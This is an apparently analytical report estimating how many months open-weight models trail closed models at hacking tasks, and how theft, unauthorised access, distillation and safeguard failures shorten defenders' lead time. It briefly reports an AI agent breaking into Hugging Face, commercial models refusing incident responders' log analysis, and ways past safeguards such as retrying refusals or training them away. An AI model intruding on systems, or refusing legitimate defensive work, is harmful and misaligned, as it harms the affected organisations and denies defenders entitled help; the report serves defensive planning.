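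AISI and CAISI then tested Kimi K3 together, shortly before Moonshot was due to release its weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2. On "The Last Ones", it reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable US models. AISI and CAISI did not give a lag in months. They estimated Kimi K3's overall hacking ability from ExploitBench alone, so its position on CAISI's scale is uncertain.

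Kimi K3 also finished the whole range in one of its ten attempts. The best closed models had finished it in six and seven out of ten. If Kimi K3's true success rate is 10%, an attacker who makes ten attempts has about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. But one success in ten attempts is compatible with a true rate anywhere from under 1% to over 40%. On a guarded network, a few failed attempts might also alert the defenders.

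### Time horizons

Another method measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a skilled person. Researchers record or estimate this time for many tasks, fit a curve of a model's success rate against it, and find the task length at which the success rate is 50%, called the model's time horizon. *Extending cyber task horizons* (2025), a project update, describes an early version of this for hacking, using five benchmarks and a method borrowed from the evaluation group METR.

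The best models of mid-2025 had a horizon of six minutes in that study. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, a larger study by Lyptus Research put Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex at roughly three hours in early 2026. The larger study used 291 tasks, and according to the newsletter *Import AI 452*, ten security professionals calibrated its time estimates. This increase is about thirtyfold, far more than either study's doubling time of five to six months would produce in under a year. Much of it must therefore come from differences in method, such as the single attempt that models got in the earlier study. Horizons from different studies are not comparable, but measuring a lag within one study avoids this problem.

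Lyptus Research found that horizons had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, and that the open-weight model GLM-5 was also 5.7 months behind the frontier. The two figures measure different things, but a simple formula connects them:

lag = doubling time × log₂(frontier horizon / follower's horizon)

A lag of one doubling time means that GLM-5 could handle tasks about half as long as the best closed models could, or roughly an hour and a half of expert work.

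The study also shows that the result depends heavily on how many tokens a tester allows. GPT-5.3 Codex had a horizon of 3.1 hours with two million tokens and 10.5 hours with ten million. By the same formula, that increase equals about ten months of progress, which is longer than the lag itself. A comparison could therefore be wrong by months if one group of models had a more suitable budget than the other.

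### Counting to the release or to today

Epoch AI's Cyber ECI applies the method of Epoch's general index to hacking tests. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the top open-weight model in October 2026 was GLM-5.3, with a score of 160. Among closed models, GPT-5.4 had scored 157 in March, and GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview had scored 162 and 165 in April. That puts GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the closed frontier, though Mantell and Stewart caution that some scores come from only a few tests.

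This lag runs to October, about two months after GLM-5.3 came out. Counting from the April models to its release in August gives a little over four months. CAISI also put GLM-5.3 about four months behind the US frontier, according to *SoK*, a review of how well AI models find and fix software flaws (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026). The lag kept growing after GLM-5.3's release, so the estimates agree better than they seem to.

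Lbath and colleagues made a broader estimate from twelve security benchmarks. They fitted parallel trend lines to the closed and open-weight models that had set records since 2024, then measured the distance between the lines. They estimated a lag of eight months, with a range of 5.4 to 10. This is longer than the newer figures, probably in part because the average includes 2025, when AISI also found longer lags.

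Lbath and colleagues also looked for the first documented successes on real software and found even longer lags. Around June 2025, an AI agent (a model that plans and carries out a task with software tools) first found flaws without human help and was right most of the time. The first open-weight case came about ten months later, when the Chrome team confirmed flaws reported by an agent running on Kimi K2.5. The delay for expert-level accuracy was nearly 14 months. They treat these delays as upper bounds, because a model may be able to do something long before anyone tries it and publishes the result.

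### Finding a flaw, exploiting it and finishing the attack

GLM-5.3 was ahead of every closed model on one hacking test and far behind the best on others. These are the scores in Z.ai's model card:

| Model | CyberGym | ExploitBench | ExploitGym, tasks solved in six hours each |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 77.2% | 24.4% | 39 of 869 |
| Kimi K3 | 80.0% | 32.2% | 70 of 869 |
| GLM-5.3 | 84.5% | 54.4% | 130 of 869 |
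| Claude Opus 4.8 | 78.1% | 40.0% | 120 of 869 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 83.8% | 78.0% | 247 of 869 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.6% | 76.5% | 293 of 869 |

Z.ai labels the fifth row "Fable 5 (w/ fallback)", but Baptista and Chen, reporting for Reuters, attribute the same CyberGym and ExploitBench scores to Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic's restricted model. Whichever model it was, GLM-5.3 was level with it on CyberGym and more than 23 points behind on ExploitBench.

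CyberGym gives a model the code of real software and tests whether it can reproduce known flaws. The test has four levels that differ in how much information the model gets, which greatly affects the success rate. According to noze's *GLM-5.3*, GPT-4.1 succeeded 3.45% of the time with the least information and 17.12% with the most, using the same tools. Z.ai does not state in its model card which level it used.

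The bigger problem with CyberGym is that it no longer separates the best models. The six models in the table score within about seven points of each other, even though GPT-5.6 Sol solved more than seven times as many ExploitGym tasks as GLM-5.2. A lag of zero on CyberGym shows that open-weight models have caught up at reproducing flaws of this kind, but not whether they have caught up at harder work.

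ExploitBench goes further than CyberGym. A model gets a version of V8, the part of Chrome that runs code from web pages, along with the patch for one of 41 known flaws, and must build the most powerful exploit it can. The score is the share of 16 milestones it reaches, from crashing the program to running any code it likes on the target (arbitrary code execution). Kimi K3 scored 32% but didn't reach the last milestone on any of the 41 flaws, whereas the best US models reached it on 20 on average. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that GLM-5.2 never reached it either. For defenders worried about criminals taking over users' browsers, the count of full exploits is more informative than the average score.

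A model can be far behind in score but only a short time behind. GLM-5.3 scored 54.4%, well below the leading models in August but close to the 57.2% that CAISI measured for Mythos Preview. By this measure, the lag was again a little over four months, though one test isn't enough to determine whether the two models are equal.

Neither benchmark measures whether a model can sustain a long attack. Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* (2026) supports AISI's finding that sustaining long attacks was GLM-5.2's main weakness. Irregular, which tests the security of AI models, found GLM-5.2's technical skill on contained tasks comparable to that of Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. But GLM-5.2 completed none of a set of multi-stage attacks, while the three closed models did better. It often finished the reconnaissance or broke into the first machine but then failed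 to build on that.

The distinction also explains some of the more alarming news about GLM-5.2. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that two security companies, Graphistry and Semgrep, had found the model on par with leading US models. Their tests covered investigation and the discovery of flaws. eWeek's *Z.ai's GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* points out that these tests do not establish that GLM-5.2 could match Mythos Preview at building exploits or carrying out whole attacks.

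### Do official tests underrate open-weight models?

Some security practitioners think the official estimates overstate the lag because the testers do not get the best out of open-weight models. Elicitation is the effort, tools and computing used to get the best out of a model. AISI partly agrees with the criticism. It made no special effort to optimise the open-weight models, and thinks its set-up probably underestimates their ability slightly.

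Limits on time or tokens can also affect models unequally. On ExploitGym, Kimi K3 solved 36 tasks with a two-hour limit per task and 70 with a six-hour limit, an increase of 94%. GPT-5.6 Sol went from 216 to 293, an increase of 36%. Z.ai based the time limits on each model's typical speed. Kimi K3 is slow, so in two hours it could generate only about a third as much text as GLM-5.3, but an attacker could let it run longer.

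The security researcher Noah Lebovic found a much shorter lag with a private test, described in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* (2026). The models had to find and exploit ten real flaws that Lebovic's team had already discovered, including one that allowed account takeovers at a major American bank. GLM-5.1 outperformed Opus 4.6, which was only about two months older. The flaws were not public, so the models could not have learned the answers in training. However, ten scenarios is a small sample, and Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 both beat GLM-5.1.

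More computing helps closed models too, so it shrinks the lag only if open-weight models gain more from it. For the short tasks, AISI repeated its comparison with all 96 tasks and 50 million tokens per task, 20 times the original limit per attempt, and each open-weight model still matched the same closed models.

CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers with the settings Z.ai recommends, and reproduced Z.ai's published scores on a science test and a mathematics test. A faulty installation is therefore unlikely, though CAISI may not have drawn out the model's full hacking ability. Z.ai had a strong incentive to do that, and its own ExploitBench score for GLM-5.2 was only three points higher than CAISI's. Refusals do not explain much of the measured lag either. CAISI checked for refusals on ten exploit-building tasks and found that GLM-5.2 refused none of them, and AISI got past V4-Pro's occasional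 refusals by trying again.

The four-month lag on short tasks therefore looks sound. The lag of nearly seven months on the range is more doubtful, because AISI reports no similar check with a larger budget there, and a model's tools and token limit probably matter most in long attacks. A cautious defender should treat seven months as the upper end of GLM-5.2's lag.

### Matching the measure to the attack

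An attack comes within an attacker's reach once the models available to them can do every step the attacker cannot. To choose what to measure, a defender can list the steps of the attack, remove those the attacker can already do, and find the date on which an open-weight model became good enough at each remaining step. The attack comes within reach on the latest of these dates. If several attacks would cause the same harm, the defender should repeat this for each and plan for the earliest of the resulting dates.

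The best measure of the lag depends on the threat. For a criminal gang that can already move through company networks but cannot write browser exploits, it is the number of full exploits a model produces on a test like ExploitBench. The model's weakness on long attacks doesn't matter in this case, because the gang can do that part itself. For a novice who wants a model to run the whole attack, a cyber range is the better measure. Separate scores for each step would not be enough, since GLM-5.2 could do many of the steps but failed to join them together. If the worry is that many more people will be able to reproduce known flaws, CyberGym is the closest match, and by August 2026 it showed no remaining lag. A combined scale such as the Cyber ECI is most useful for general planning, when nobody knows which attack to expect.

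How reliable the model has to be also depends on the attack. An attacker building an exploit can test it on their own computer as often as they like, so one success in many attempts may be enough. An attacker inside a guarded network may get only one attempt, so the model's success rate matters more than whether it has ever succeeded.

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), a study of the benefits and drawbacks of open release, separates the lag between models from the question of when an actual attack will follow.

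## Turning a lag into a window

Defenders' lead time depends on two dates:

window = first date on which the attackers in question can use an equal capability − date on which defenders begin effective use

If downloading an open-weight equal is the attackers' only option, the window follows from the lag like this:

window = lag + attackers' set-up time − defenders' delay

Suppose an open-weight model matches a closed one after six months, attackers need two weeks to get it running, and defenders need two months to get useful results from the closed model. The window is then four and a half months. For a defender who needs seven months, the window is negative, because attackers have the open-weight model running two weeks before that defender gets useful results.

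### When defenders really start

The announcement of a model is a poor starting date because the developer already has the model by then. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), staff began using an early version of Mythos Preview on 24 February, six weeks before the announcement. Defensive work before an announcement lengthens the window, but only for software that the developer examines itself. *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic's May update on its programme for selected defenders, reports that the company scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects over "the last few months". Everyone who runs that software could benefit without access to the model, but a bank's in-house payment system gains nothing until the bank has access.

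Public release is no better as a starting date, because chosen partners may have been using the model for months by then, and the developer may never release it.

Everyone outside the company faces several delays in sequence, so the delays add up. Vetting usually comes first. About 50 organisations had access to Mythos Preview in April. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) added about 150 more on 2 June, many of them in power, water and healthcare, but each had to meet security requirements before it could start. One person told Retail Banker International that the checks for European banks could take days or weeks. Political delays can be longer. British banks still had no access six weeks after the Bank of England first became concerned, and Traders Union's *UK banks remain blocked from Mythos AI access* reports that the Bank's governor, Andrew Bailey, put this down to political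 delays in the United States.

The first partners learned to use the model quickly, and most had each found hundreds of serious flaws within a month. They maintain some of the world's most important software, so they are probably not typical. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) warns that defenders often adopt new tools more slowly than attackers, partly because they do not trust tools whose reasoning they cannot follow. *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (2025) expects defenders with little money or expertise to benefit little in the short term. Defenders may also need a good harness, meaning software that narrows down the code and points the model at likely targets. In tests that SC Media UK describes, replacing a bare prompt with a good harness made more difference than changing models. Anthropic now offers its own harness to qualifying security teams, which should shorten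 this delay for teams that get the model later.

Safeguards can prevent even a practised defender with access to frontier models from using them effectively. In July 2026, an AI agent broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* reports that the response team tried to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events with commercial frontier models, which refused because the records contained real attack commands. The team completed the analysis with GLM-5.2 on its own machines.

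The starting date can therefore differ by months between defenders. Suppose attackers got a model as capable as Mythos Preview on 7 October 2026, six months after the announcement. Anthropic would have had a window of more than seven months if it began scanning on 24 February. A partner that got access at the announcement and needed a month to learn the tool would have had five months. A water company that joined on 2 June and needed a month to meet the security requirements and another to learn the tool would have had about two months.

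A defender outside the programme might have no window at all. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* gives illustrative figures in which sophisticated attackers need just over a year on average to get an adequate substitute for a restricted model, while ordinary defenders need about 17 months. Restriction would then give those attackers a lead of more than four months over the defenders it leaves out. The figures are assumed, not measured, but they show why an estimate has to specify which defenders it covers as well as which attackers.

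### The earliest route ends the window

Attackers can reach an equal capability in at least four ways:

- **An open-weight match.** A developer publishes the weights of an equally capable model.
- **A rival's weakly guarded service.** Another company sells access to an equal model and does little to prevent misuse. This can happen before the weights come out. Moonshot opened access to Kimi K3 eleven days before it published them.
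- **Theft.** Someone copies the weights of the original model.
- **Failed safeguards.** Attackers get access to the original and talk it out of its restrictions, or misuse an approved customer's account.

The window ends on the earliest of the four dates. A rival's equally capable model does not end it if the rival's safeguards hold. Epoch AI notes the argument that GPT-5.5 was on par with Mythos Preview on a range of hacking benchmarks, yet its launch led to no catastrophe. General release of the original model lets many more defenders start, but it also makes the fourth route much easier to try.

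The list is incomplete. Toner points out that someone might find a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking.

Several unlikely routes can together make an early end likely. Suppose that by month six the chance is 30% for an open-weight match, 20% for a rival's service, 10% for theft and 10% for failed safeguards. If the four are independent, the chance that all of them are still closed is

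0.7 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.45

so the chance that at least one has opened is about 55%. A planner who looked only at open-weight models would have put it at 30%.

The routes are probably not independent. A cheaper way to train models would help both an open-weight developer and a closed rival, so these two routes would tend to open together. The combined chance falls to 30% at one extreme, where the other routes open only if an open-weight match has also arrived, and rises to 70% at the other, where no two routes ever open together. Something close to the second case could happen if spies lost interest in stealing a model once they could buy an equally capable one.

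Moderate correlation changes the total only slightly. Suppose there is a one-in-four chance that a cheap training method leaks. If it does, the chance of a match by month six is 60% for an open-weight model and 50% for a rival's service. If it does not, the chances are 20% and 10%. The averages are still 30% and 20%, and the combined chance is 52% instead of 55%. But learning of a leak should raise the combined chance to 84%, and learning that there was none should lower it to 42%. Correlation therefore affects later revisions more than the first estimate.

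*Who Does Withholding Delay?* uses a simpler method. It gives each route a constant hazard rate, the chance per unit of time that the route opens if it has not opened already. The rates of independent routes can be added together. In the example, the combined rate would be about 0.13 a month, which implies a 12% chance that the window closes in the first month. A constant rate is reasonable for theft or failed safeguards, which could happen on any day. It is a poor fit for an open-weight match, because a follower first has to train the model. For that route, the record of past lags is a better guide to how the chance grows from month to month.

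### Which attackers can take which route

*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) describes attackers by six attributes: technical skill with AI, knowledge of the field they want to do harm in, organisation, equipment, money and patience. Each attribute has four or five levels. Someone at the lowest level of technical skill can only type prompts into an existing service. Someone at the second level can run a model themselves, and someone at the fourth can retrain it. Budgets range from under $1,000 to over $10 million. Zhang stresses that the combination of attributes matters, since a small extremist cell might have little money but plenty of expertise and time.

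Three rough profiles show how the attributes determine the route:

| Attacker | Routes most likely to open first | Main sources of delay |
|---|---|---|
| Lone criminal | A weakly guarded service, failed safeguards | Skill, hardware |
| Ransomware group | A weakly guarded service, an open-weight match on rented machines | Set-up time, cost of large models |
| State intelligence service | Theft, a closed model from a domestic company | The original developer's security |

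A lone criminal who can only write prompts gains little from having a model's weights, and will look for the service with the weakest safeguards. Chan calls this "safety arbitrage" in *AI risks from non-state actors*, and wants the United States and China to agree on common safeguards so that neither country's models become the easy option. A more skilled criminal could run a model at home, but would have to wait roughly a year for frontier capabilities to reach a model that fits on a gaming graphics card.

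Renting hardware shortens that wait for anyone with money. Moonshot recommends at least 64 accelerators (specialised AI chips) for Kimi K3. At an assumed $3 an hour each, renting them would cost about $4,600 a day, or $138,000 a month. A lone criminal could perhaps pay for a day, and a successful ransomware group could pay for months. An attacker could probably manage with fewer chips, since about 18 with 80 gigabytes of memory each would hold a compressed copy of the weights. Kimi K3.1 Pro is slightly larger, at three trillion parameters (Franzen, 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*).

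Renting by the token is cheaper still, because many customers share the machines. At the prices AISI used, even a long attack with an open-weight model costs under $50, which delays hardly anyone. The remaining obstacle is the hosting company, which can notice an attack and close the account. This gives careful criminals a reason to use private hardware instead.

A state intelligence service can use every route open to a criminal and some that are not, so defenders never have a longer window against the state than against the criminal. Their window against the state may be zero. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* points out that restricting a model takes nothing away from a state that already has an adequate substitute, and may leave defenders with fewer tools. The restriction could still be worthwhile if it delayed criminals enough.

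Attackers may not need an open-weight model that equals the best closed one. SC Media UK reports that cheaper models, run many times with a good harness, can find valuable flaws before any open-weight model reaches that level. For attacks that this approach makes possible, the window closes earlier than an estimate based on benchmarks would indicate.

### When a model is ahead of the trend

The average lag is too short for a model that is far better than the trend predicted. Say the frontier normally reaches the level *F(t)* at date *t*, and open-weight models are always *L* months behind, at *F(t − L)*. A closed model that comes out at date 0 and is *J* months ahead of trend has the level *F(J)*. Open-weight models reach that level when *t − L = J*, so

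months until an open-weight match = L + J

If the frontier gains 14 points a year on an index, a model that scores 6 points above the trend is about five months ahead of it. Adding a lag of six months, others should match that model after about 11 months.

The lag in this formula must be the distance between two trends. A lag measured from record-setting models already includes part of their jumps, so adding *J* would count that part twice. *How far behind are open models* describes a related bias. The first model to cross a benchmark threshold tends to have had some luck, and closed developers often have more models in the test and so more chances to be lucky. This could make the measured lag too long even without *J*.

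The formula fails if followers jump too. Whatever produced the leader's jump, such as a new training method or more practice at hacking, may work for others as soon as they learn of it. If followers advance *K* months beyond their own trend, they catch up after *L + J − K* months, and if they copy the whole jump, they catch up after *L*. Something close to the second case seems to have happened in hacking in 2026. The frontier jumped in April, and in July UK AISI and CAISI still found Kimi K3 far behind the best US models. But AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights were released in November, did about as well on three new simulated networks as a closed model from June. The lag was about five months, so it had "broadly held" despite the jump.

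Faster progress also complicates the calculation, because *J* depends on the speed of the trend. A model that can handle hacking tasks four times as long as expected is two doublings ahead. Lyptus Research found a doubling time of 5.7 months for the period since 2024, but the figure since 2019 is 9.8 months, according to The Decoder. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* cites a UK government assessment that the doubling time had fallen from eight months to four. The model would be almost 20 months ahead of the slowest of these trends and eight months ahead of the fastest. A planner who used the slowest trend when the fastest was correct would expect a window about a year too long.

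People also disagree about *L*. In June, Uren (2026) argued in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that open-weight models had already closed the gap, while AISI measured a gap of four to seven months at about the same time. AISI's tests are the stronger evidence for whole attacks, but Uren's view is easier to defend for finding flaws. It is safest to treat *L* as the early end of the range for an open-weight match and *L + J* as the late end. Both ends hold only if somebody publishes the weights.

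Each jump also starts a new window. The closed model that Kimi K3.1 Pro matched was no longer at the frontier. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models broke into its hardest simulated network in every completed run, which GPT-5.6 Sol had never managed. So defenders can gain a lead at one level of ability while their lead at a lower level runs out.

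### Reporting a range

Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that it expected many other companies to have models like Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months. A planner would also need a probability for that range, since without one it could mean anything from a fair guess to near certainty. The planner would also need a date for the first company to have such a model, because the window may close long before many companies do.

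A more useful report gives the chance that each route has opened by several dates and then combines them. The table continues the earlier example for a ransomware group, with invented figures and independent routes:

| Months after defenders start | Open-weight match | Rival's service | Theft | Failed safeguards | Window closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2% | 3% | 3% | 3% | 11% |
| 4 | 10% | 10% | 7% | 7% | 30% |
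| 6 | 30% | 20% | 10% | 10% | 55% |
| 9 | 60% | 40% | 15% | 15% | 83% |
| 12 | 80% | 55% | 19% | 19% | 94% |

There is about a 10% chance that the window lasts two months or less, a 50% chance that it lasts less than five or six months, and a 90% chance that it ends by month 11. The average is about six months, but a few long windows raise it, so a defender who planned to finish in six months would be late more often than not.

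Being late usually costs more than being early, which is a reason to plan for a date well before the middle of the range. Let *c* be the cost of finishing a month sooner, in overtime or postponed projects, and *k* the expected damage from a month of exposure after the window closes. Finishing a month later saves *c* but adds *k* multiplied by the chance that the window has already closed. The two balance when

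chance that the window has closed = c / k

If being exposed is twice as bad as hurrying, the defender should aim to finish by the date when there is a 50% chance that the capability has spread, which is between five and six months away. If it is ten times as bad, the target is the date when that chance is 10%, about two months away. The ratio could be even higher for a hospital or a power grid. Defenders who can't finish by their target date should start with the work that reduces the damage most.

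This rule assumes that defenders know how long their work will take. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* gives a formula for when they do not. Defenders finish at an average rate *μ*, attackers obtain a substitute at a rate *λ*, and the developer will release the model publicly at time *τ*. The chance that defenders finish before both is

μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

If defenders need about five months on average, attackers need about a year by other routes, and the release comes after one year, defenders have a 70% chance of being ready first. If defenders need two years and attackers need three months, the chance is only 11%, and even postponing the release forever would barely raise it. The only real remedies in that case are to speed up the defenders or slow down the attackers' other routes.

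These estimates go out of date quickly. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* suggests reviewing a release decision when new foreign weights appear, running costs fall sharply, somebody removes a model's safeguards or promised defences fail to arrive. The same events are good reasons to recalculate the window.

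## How theft, leaks and copying shorten the window

News reports use words like "leak", "theft" and "breach" for events that affect defenders' lead time very differently. Someone who copies a model's weights has its full capability permanently. Someone who gains unauthorized access to a hosted model can use it only until the developer notices and shuts them out. A rival company that trains its own model on the outputs, a practice called distillation, gains no capability at first but will probably catch up sooner.

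### Stolen weights

A thief who copies the weights skips the lag. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, the US research organisation RAND (2024) points out that the thief needs only hardware to run the model and knowledge of its architecture, which the thief may be able to infer from the weights. The developer can't see how the copy is used, and the thief can train away its refusals. A state with its own data centres could probably start using the model within days, while a criminal gang would have to rent machines, as it would for a large open-weight model.

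Who else gets access to a stolen model depends on the thief. An intelligence service has good reasons to keep the model secret, since publishing it would expose the theft and arm the service's rivals. In that case, the theft ends the window against that state but doesn't shorten the window against criminals. If the thief posts the weights online, anyone can use the model, just as if the developer had published them. RAND counts at least one and perhaps two irreversible leaks of leading models, citing a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in early 2024.

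Spies can also steal the methods behind a model. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) says these are harder to isolate than weights because they are spread across code, documents and people's heads, and some can be explained in a short conversation. A thief who has only the methods must still train a model, so the theft shortens the window but does not close it immediately.

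### Adding theft to the estimate

Suppose that theft has a constant hazard rate of *h* per year. The chance that nobody has stolen the model by time *t* is then e^(−ht). If an open-weight match would otherwise end the window after a lag of *L* years, then

chance of theft before L = 1 − e^(−hL)

The expected window is the chance that the model is still safe, added up over every moment from the start until *L*:

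expected window = (1 − e^(−hL)) / h

For a lag of six months, and defenders who start as soon as the model exists, the results are:

| Theft rate per year | Chance of theft within six months | Expected window | Time until there is a 10% chance that the window has closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5% | 5.9 months | 6 months |
| 0.5 | 22% | 5.3 months | 2.5 months |
| 1 | 39% | 4.7 months | 1.3 months |

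(A rate of 1 does not make theft certain within a year. The chance is 63%.)

Theft at a rate of 0.5 shortens the expected window by only about three weeks, but that figure combines a 78% chance that defenders lose no time with a 22% chance that the window closes early, after about three months on average. The last column is more useful than the expected window to a hospital or a power company, for which a month of exposure may be ten times as bad as having to finish a month sooner. Raising the theft rate from 0.1 to 0.5 brings such an organization's target date forward from six months to two and a half.

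The average also doesn't show that a secret theft gives defenders no warning. When someone publishes an open-weight model, defenders hear about it the same day and can drop other work. After a secret theft, they carry on with a plan that assumes months of safety, perhaps with the most important repairs scheduled for the end. Many national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. No news of a theft is therefore weak evidence that none has happened. Suppose the theft rate is 0.5 and a quarter of thefts become public within the six months. If six months pass with no news of a theft, the chance that someone has stolen the model is still 18%, compared with 22% before taking the lack of news into account.

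The weights can be stolen as soon as training ends, before a defender's window opens. Suppose a hospital software company gets its first useful results from a model two and a half months after training ends, and an open-weight model is expected to match it five months later. At a theft rate of 0.5 per year, there is a 10% chance that a thief already has the model when the company starts, which would leave the company no window against that thief. Including the risk of theft after that point, its expected window falls from five months to about four.

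Theft matters more for a model that is far ahead of the trend, because there is more time to steal it. With a lag of 11 months and a rate *h* of 0.5 per year, the chance of theft rises to 37% and the expected window is about nine months. The expected window can never exceed 1/*h*, however long the lag, so at a rate of 1 per year the limit is one year. The rate is probably also higher for such a model, because it is more worth stealing. Once a developer is well ahead, better security may therefore give defenders more time than a bigger lead would.

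### How likely theft is

No one has measured the theft rate, but RAND's five security levels give some idea of who could succeed. Each level describes the attackers that a system can probably stop:

- **SL1:** amateurs.
- **SL2:** most professional hackers, when they make an opportunistic attempt with moderate effort.
- **SL3:** criminal syndicates and insiders, such as disgruntled employees.
- **SL4:** most standard operations by the leading state-backed groups, of which the top nations can carry out more than 100 a year.
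- **SL5:** most of the handful of operations to which the most capable states give top priority.

RAND wrote in 2024 that reaching SL5 was "currently not possible". The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) suggests that this had not changed much. It is a first revision with 43 controls and concentrates on buildings, hardware and staff that take years to plan. Its target date for security against nation states is 2028 or 2029.

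The experts RAND interviewed largely agreed about the lower levels but disagreed deeply about the top two. Some thought SL3 measures would keep out every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. Any estimate of the rate of theft by a major state should therefore cover a very wide range.

Developers' own statements narrow the uncertainty only a little. In a 2025 talk, *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security*, METR's policy director Chris Painter says that companies' safety policies typically promise stronger security once a model reaches a dangerous capability, such as guiding a novice through making a biological weapon. RAND's security levels have strongly influenced these policies, with SL3 as the standard for keeping out non-state hackers and higher levels for states. Painter notes some debate about whether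 a company can keep a state out at all, or for how long. Outsiders also cannot easily check whether companies keep their promises. *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and model weights, notes that companies do not publish the security level they have reached, and that some weights were still on researchers' own machines and laptops.

If about ten companies had models worth stealing in the two years before RAND's report, the two known leaks imply a rate of roughly 0.1 per company per year. This crude estimate could be too high for closed frontier models, because Meta and Mistral publish many of their models anyway and may have guarded the leaked ones less closely. It could also be far too low, because it leaves out thefts that stayed secret.

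Repeated attempts make the higher rates plausible. RAND estimated the chance that a single operation succeeds, but a determined state can try again. Ten attempts a year with a 5% chance each would give a rate of about 0.5 successes a year. For criminals facing a developer that has actually reached SL3, a rate of 0.1 or less seems reasonable. For a leading intelligence service, anything from 0.1 to well over 1 is defensible. A defender whose main worry is such a service should not rely on having any window.

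### Unauthorised use of Mythos Preview

In the best-known incident of 2026, a handful of people in a private online chat group began using Claude Mythos Preview through an outside vendor's systems on 7 April, the day Anthropic announced it. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that the group had used the model continuously, but not for cyberattacks, and still had access about two weeks later. Anthropic said it was investigating and had found no evidence of any effect on its core systems, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model*. The reports describe people using a hosted model, despite the word "leaked" in the first headline, and nobody reported that a copy of the weights got out.

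A partner that began work on the day of the announcement had no window against this group. But only a few people gained access, and Anthropic could end it once it knew where they were getting in. That would largely reopen the window, though an intruder would still know about any software flaws the model had already found. The developer may also have records of the intruder's requests, which defenders could use to decide what to fix first, whereas a thief running a stolen copy leaves no such records.

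David Lindner, chief information security officer at Contrast Security, told Fortune that the incident was "bound to happen" because thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access. He also concluded that China must already have got in, but this was a guess without direct evidence.

The point about the number of partners is stronger, and simple arithmetic supports it. Suppose each partner organisation has a 1% chance per year of letting an outsider in. With 50 partners, the combined rate is 0.5 intrusions a year, and the chance of at least one within six months is 22%. With 200 partners, about as many as Anthropic had invited by June, the rate is 2 a year and the chance is 63%. Inviting more defenders gives more of them a window but makes it more likely that an outsider gets in. That may still be a good trade if the developer can spot intruders quickly, because the harm then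 depends on how long they stay.

### What developers and governments said about distillation

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million, Moonshot for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for over 150,000. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. Anthropic concluded that the rapid progress of such companies depends "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models, and warned that the resulting models are unlikely to keep the originals' safeguards. According to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), OpenAI made similar accusations early in the year.

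In a joint advisory on distillation in September, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) added Alibaba, StepFun and Z.ai to the list and described distillation as the "critical core" of how all six companies develop models. The agencies say that distillation makes development "significantly shorter", and that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. If so, Moonshot worked fast, because Kimi K3 came out about five weeks after Fable 5. China's Ministry of Commerce replied that the accusations had no factual or legal basis and that distillation is a neutral, widely used technique, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026).

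The evidence that Chinese companies used American models on a large scale looks fairly strong. Anthropic traced some accounts to individual researchers at DeepSeek, and matched the timing of MiniMax's campaign to the company's public product plans. The evidence that using American models was central to their progress is weaker. The agencies' list of models that DeepSeek used to train R1 and V3 includes GPT-5, which came out seven months after R1, so at least part of the list can only apply to later versions of V3. Anthropic also has a stake in the conclusion, since it uses the finding to argue for export controls on chips.

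### How far distillation explains followers' speed

The number of exchanges is a poor measure of how much a follower learned from them. As a benchmark, Epoch AI uses the roughly 4 billion tokens that were enough to distil DeepSeek-R1 into smaller models. At 10,000 tokens per exchange, a guess Epoch AI takes from Nathan Lambert, MiniMax would have collected about 130 billion tokens, Moonshot 34 billion and DeepSeek 1.5 billion. By this measure, distillation from Claude could have helped MiniMax and Moonshot a great deal and DeepSeek much less, though DeepSeek may have taken more from other companies' models.

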